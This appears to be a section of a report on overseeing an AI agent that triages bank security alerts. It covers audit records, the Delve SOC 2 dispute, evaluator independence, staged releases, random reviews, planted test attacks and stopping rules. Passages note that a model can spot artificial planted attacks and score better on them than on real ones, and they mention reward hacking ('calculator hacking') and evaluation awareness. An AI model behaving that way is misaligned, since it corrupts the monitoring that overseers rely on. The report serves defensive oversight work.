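| Input | The complete alert, received on 3 March at 02:14, with the fields that outsiders can write marked |
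| Model and instructions | Model version 5.1, instructions version 23, low reasoning setting |
| Tool calls | One search for the exact web path, completed without error |
| Retrieved evidence | No records |
| Verdict | "Benign", with the explanation that the analyst saw |
| Approver | An analyst, after 72 seconds. The manager had approved automatic closure of web alerts for model version 5.0 |
| Action | Software closed the alert at 02:31, and nobody reopened it |

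A good record can prevent some mistakes as well as explain them. The manager had approved version 5.0, but version 5.1 judged the alert. Ordinary software could have compared the two version numbers and kept every alert open until the manager approved the new version.

The system should save the results of each search as well as the query. Banks delete old logs, and some entries arrive late, so the same search could return different results later. Ordinary software should write the record, because a model's account of its own searches may be wrong, and neither the vendor nor an intruder should be able to edit it. The model's verdict on the same alert varies between runs, so investigators should replay the alert several times and report how often the model closes it.

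Many companies would struggle to assemble such a record, as Duraphe explained in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, written in September 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most companies connect their agents to data and tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Its latest release lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems, much as it would for employees. But the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what an agent does with that permission.

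The bank might therefore be able to prove that its triage agent was allowed to search the web logs, but not that it searched them for a particular alert. The bank would have to keep that record itself, for example by giving each alert a number and requiring every tool to save that number with the search and its result.

### Who wrote the auditor's conclusion?

Good records are of little use if the auditor doesn't examine them. The professional rules for SOC 2 reports require auditors to be independent of the company they examine, design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Before the best-known recent dispute about this, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume work could damage quality and objectivity.

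That dispute concerns Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other audits. In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the start-up wrote auditors' conclusions, test procedures and final reports before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. According to DeepDelver, the software also offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and let clients publish a web page describing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them.

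Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, which restates allegations based on reports leaked from Delve, says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same text, including grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of operation, stated that there had been no security incidents and no personnel changes. If those figures are right, it is hard to believe that anyone checked, since some of the 259 companies would surely have hired or lost someone.

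Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. Delve says that independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the ready-made documents are templates customers have to adapt. It argues that similar wording is to be expected because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls.

Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud when it describes a common control. What the reports contained before the auditors began matters more. Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit, and that the auditors test the controls afterwards. This is harmless if the draft only describes the company and its systems, but if it already states the results of the auditor's tests, the auditor is signing a conclusion that someone else wrote before the testing.

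By early April, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's founders called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign". But according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering free repeat audits, and one founder admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. None of this shows whether Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions.

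The accounting profession has responded by changing how it checks its members. In May, the Journal of Accountancy reported on guidance that peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, should look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes or testing procedures across different clients. If a firm relied too heavily on compliance software and broke professional standards, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let an outside party review its completed audits.

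The bank can't wait for peer reviewers, since IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability themselves. It can ask the vendor's auditor when the tests took place and which records they covered. It should also ask how often the auditor reports exceptions, because if every company passes, a pass doesn't help the bank tell a careful vendor from a careless one. DeepDelver claims that Delve's staff promised that no client had ever failed an audit.

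### The right to publish

An auditor's independence also depends on who controls publication. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know whether the same review would have changed an unfavourable one.

The bank could negotiate better terms for whoever evaluates its triage product. The table compares two invented contracts. Under both, evaluators can publish without the vendor's approval.

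| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One organisation | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What the vendor may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

More organisations examine Vendor B's product, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem, but each must stay within its agreed scope. A right to redact is also less dangerous than a right to approve, provided readers can see where something is missing. The vendor could still redact a great deal as "confidential information" if it alone decides what is confidential.

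The assessments model developers arrange can't replace such a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical safety capabilities and protections. These assessments don't measure how many attacks on the bank a triage product would miss.

The bank's own contract could combine the better terms of both vendors by letting an outside evaluator report to the bank without the vendor's approval, limiting redactions to named subjects and capping any delay at a few days. Delay is particularly harmful in security. If the bank faced ten attacks a day and a new version missed 40% of them, about 360 attacks would be missed during a 90-day delay in reporting.

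### Trying out third-party assurance

Independent evaluators also need a method, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed one at Carnegie Mellon University. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* defines "assurance" as examining both a system's results and the process that produced them, at several points in the system's life, in order to improve it. The paper uses "audit" more narrowly than this report does, to mean an examination mainly of results after deployment.

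The prototype has four parts. A matrix sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, and an interview guide provides questions for everyone involved, including users and the people affected. The evaluator then rates both the process and its results against a list of good practices and writes a report with recommendations.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two real systems, one that tagged business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system, and learned that the method has to be flexible and that the timing of the examination matters.

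This evidence is encouraging but limited. The method's designers ran both trials themselves, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without applying it to a system of their own. The study wasn't designed to show that better processes cause better results, and neither system made security decisions. Still, the interviews would suit the bank well, because they could uncover process failures like those behind the €3 million theft.

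### When the approval no longer applies

An examination before approval covers the system as it was at that time. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and concluded that the frameworks rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. They propose an approach borrowed from cybersecurity, in which each claim about a system depends on particular controls and software keeps collecting evidence that those controls work. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it fails too.

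Lupo and colleagues rated their own framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they designed, which is weak support for it. The basic idea is sound, but the result depends on what the software collects. If it checks only that the vendor ran a test, the bank will get constantly updated assurance that someone tested the model, no matter how many attacks the model missed.

Some changes should trigger a new test before the model closes any more of the affected alerts.

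| Change | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour could change, including how the model treats empty searches | Everything in the original approval test |
| New instructions | The model may close alerts more readily | The full set of test attacks and a replay of recent alerts |
| New data source | The model may misread it, or outsiders may be able to write to it | Attacks that leave traces there, and attempts to plant text in it |
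| New type of attack | No earlier result covers it | Staged examples, with no automatic closure until the model passes |

The bank could start testing a new model version by replaying old alerts. *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (AI Brief, 2026) describes a similar method called Deployment Simulation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs past conversations through it to estimate how it will behave, and simulates the agent's tool calls so that they can't affect live systems. According to AI Brief, this helped uncover a problem called calculator hacking before release.

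The bank could replay a month of alerts and have analysts investigate only those on which the old and new versions' verdicts differ. It first needs to know how often the old version gives different verdicts on the same alert. If identical runs differ on 2% of alerts, as in the malware study described at the start, there would be 200 differences a day even if the version hadn't changed. A replay also requires the original logs, because the new version may request searches that the old one didn't. Comparing verdicts can't reveal an attack if both versions close the alert, so the bank should include attacks it already knows about.

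The release itself can then proceed in stages:

1. The new version judges live alerts but closes nothing.
2. It closes 10% of the alerts for which it has approval, chosen at random. The old version handles the rest.
3. It takes over all approved alerts if it has passed every test so far.

At the second stage, even a version that missed 40% of attacks would close alerts for only about 0.4 real attacks a day, instead of four.

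A staged release is useful because tests before release miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when a few OpenAI staff used a model built for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The bank could likewise turn every attack it discovers among closed alerts into a permanent test case.

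### What random reviews find

The most obvious way to monitor the model is to review a random sample of the alerts it closes. At the miss rate of 3.1%, about one closed alert in 32,000 is a missed attack. If analysts investigate 200 closed alerts a day, they will find a missed attack about once every 160 days, assuming they always recognise one. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews take 33 hours a day, the work of more than four analysts.

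The sample covers about 2% of closures, so it catches about 2% of the missed attacks. For each one the analysts find, the model will have missed around 50, whatever its miss rate. If an update raised the miss rate to 40%, the analysts would take about 12 days on average to find their first missed attack, and by then the model would have closed alerts for about 50 attacks.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence. If the analysts investigated 32,000 closures over 160 days and found no attacks, the bank could use the 3/n rule to rule out only a miss rate above about 9%. It could draw the same conclusion if the model caught 32 independent planted attacks in a row, provided they resembled real ones.

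Analysts can find more attacks if they concentrate on suspicious closures. Suppose closures after an empty search make up 10% of the total but contain 60% of the missed attacks. Reviewing 200 of those closures a day would uncover a missed attack about every 27 days instead of every 160. But the sample would overstate the miss rate unless the bank corrected for how it chose the alerts.

### Planted attacks

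A planted attack is one that the bank stages itself and feeds into the normal flow of alerts. The monitoring team keeps a secret list of these alerts, so it knows the right answer immediately. If the model closes one, it has missed the attack. If it escalates one, the team can also see whether the analyst recognises the attack. Analysts shouldn't be able to consult the list before they give a verdict, but the team must be able to stop them before they shut down a payment server over a test.

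Suppose the team plants 20 attacks a day, and software pauses automatic closure whenever the model misses four or more. The table assumes that the attacks are unrelated.

| True miss rate | Chance of a pause on any one day | Average time until a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.3% | About 11 months |
| 6.2% | 3% | About a month |
| 10% | 13% | About a week |
| 40% | 98% | One day |

This rule catches a disastrous update almost at once and causes about one needless pause a year. It is slow to detect a doubling of the miss rate, so the bank should also count misses over longer periods. Over 30 days and 600 planted attacks, the bank would expect about 19 misses at the old rate and 37 at double that rate. Many of the 600 would be variations on the same intrusions, so the bank would need a larger difference before concluding that the miss rate had risen.

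Planted attacks can only test what their designers think of. If the team inserts ready-made alerts into the queue, it learns nothing about attacks that raise no alert, which were the larger problem in Canale's simulation. Staging attacks on live systems would also test the detection rules, but it would cost more and could disrupt the bank's services. A fixed set of planted attacks also can't test how well the model handles real attackers who adapt to its verdicts.

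Planted attacks can also look artificial, for example if they all come from the same test accounts or leave unusually tidy logs. A model that uses such clues could do better on planted attacks than on real ones, which would make the measured miss rate too low. According to AI Brief, OpenAI found that replaying real conversations made models less likely to recognise an evaluation. The bank could mix planted alerts with real ones and ask analysts who haven't seen the list to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, the attacks need to look more realistic.

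The bank should still review a random sample of closures. Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to measure the miss rate, but it may reveal an attack that nobody thought to plant.

### When to stop

The bank should write down its conditions for stopping the model before the model closes its first alert, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. Besides the limit on planted attacks, these could include any unapproved version change and any alert closed without a complete record. Software can enforce those two, which matters overnight, when fewer staff may be on duty. Finding a real attack among the closed alerts could also stop the model until the team understands why the model missed it.

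Stopping the model also requires another way to handle the alerts. If the bank returned all 10,000 daily alerts to people, it would need more than 200 analysts to investigate them fully. A better plan is to keep the previous version ready to take over and to be able to stop the model from closing one type of alert at a time. The previous version would not help against a new type of attack, so people would have to investigate those alerts.

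The team also has to recheck what the model has already closed. If planted attacks expose a bad version after three days, about 30,000 closures are in doubt. The team could run the previous version on all of them, and analysts could start with the ones it escalates.
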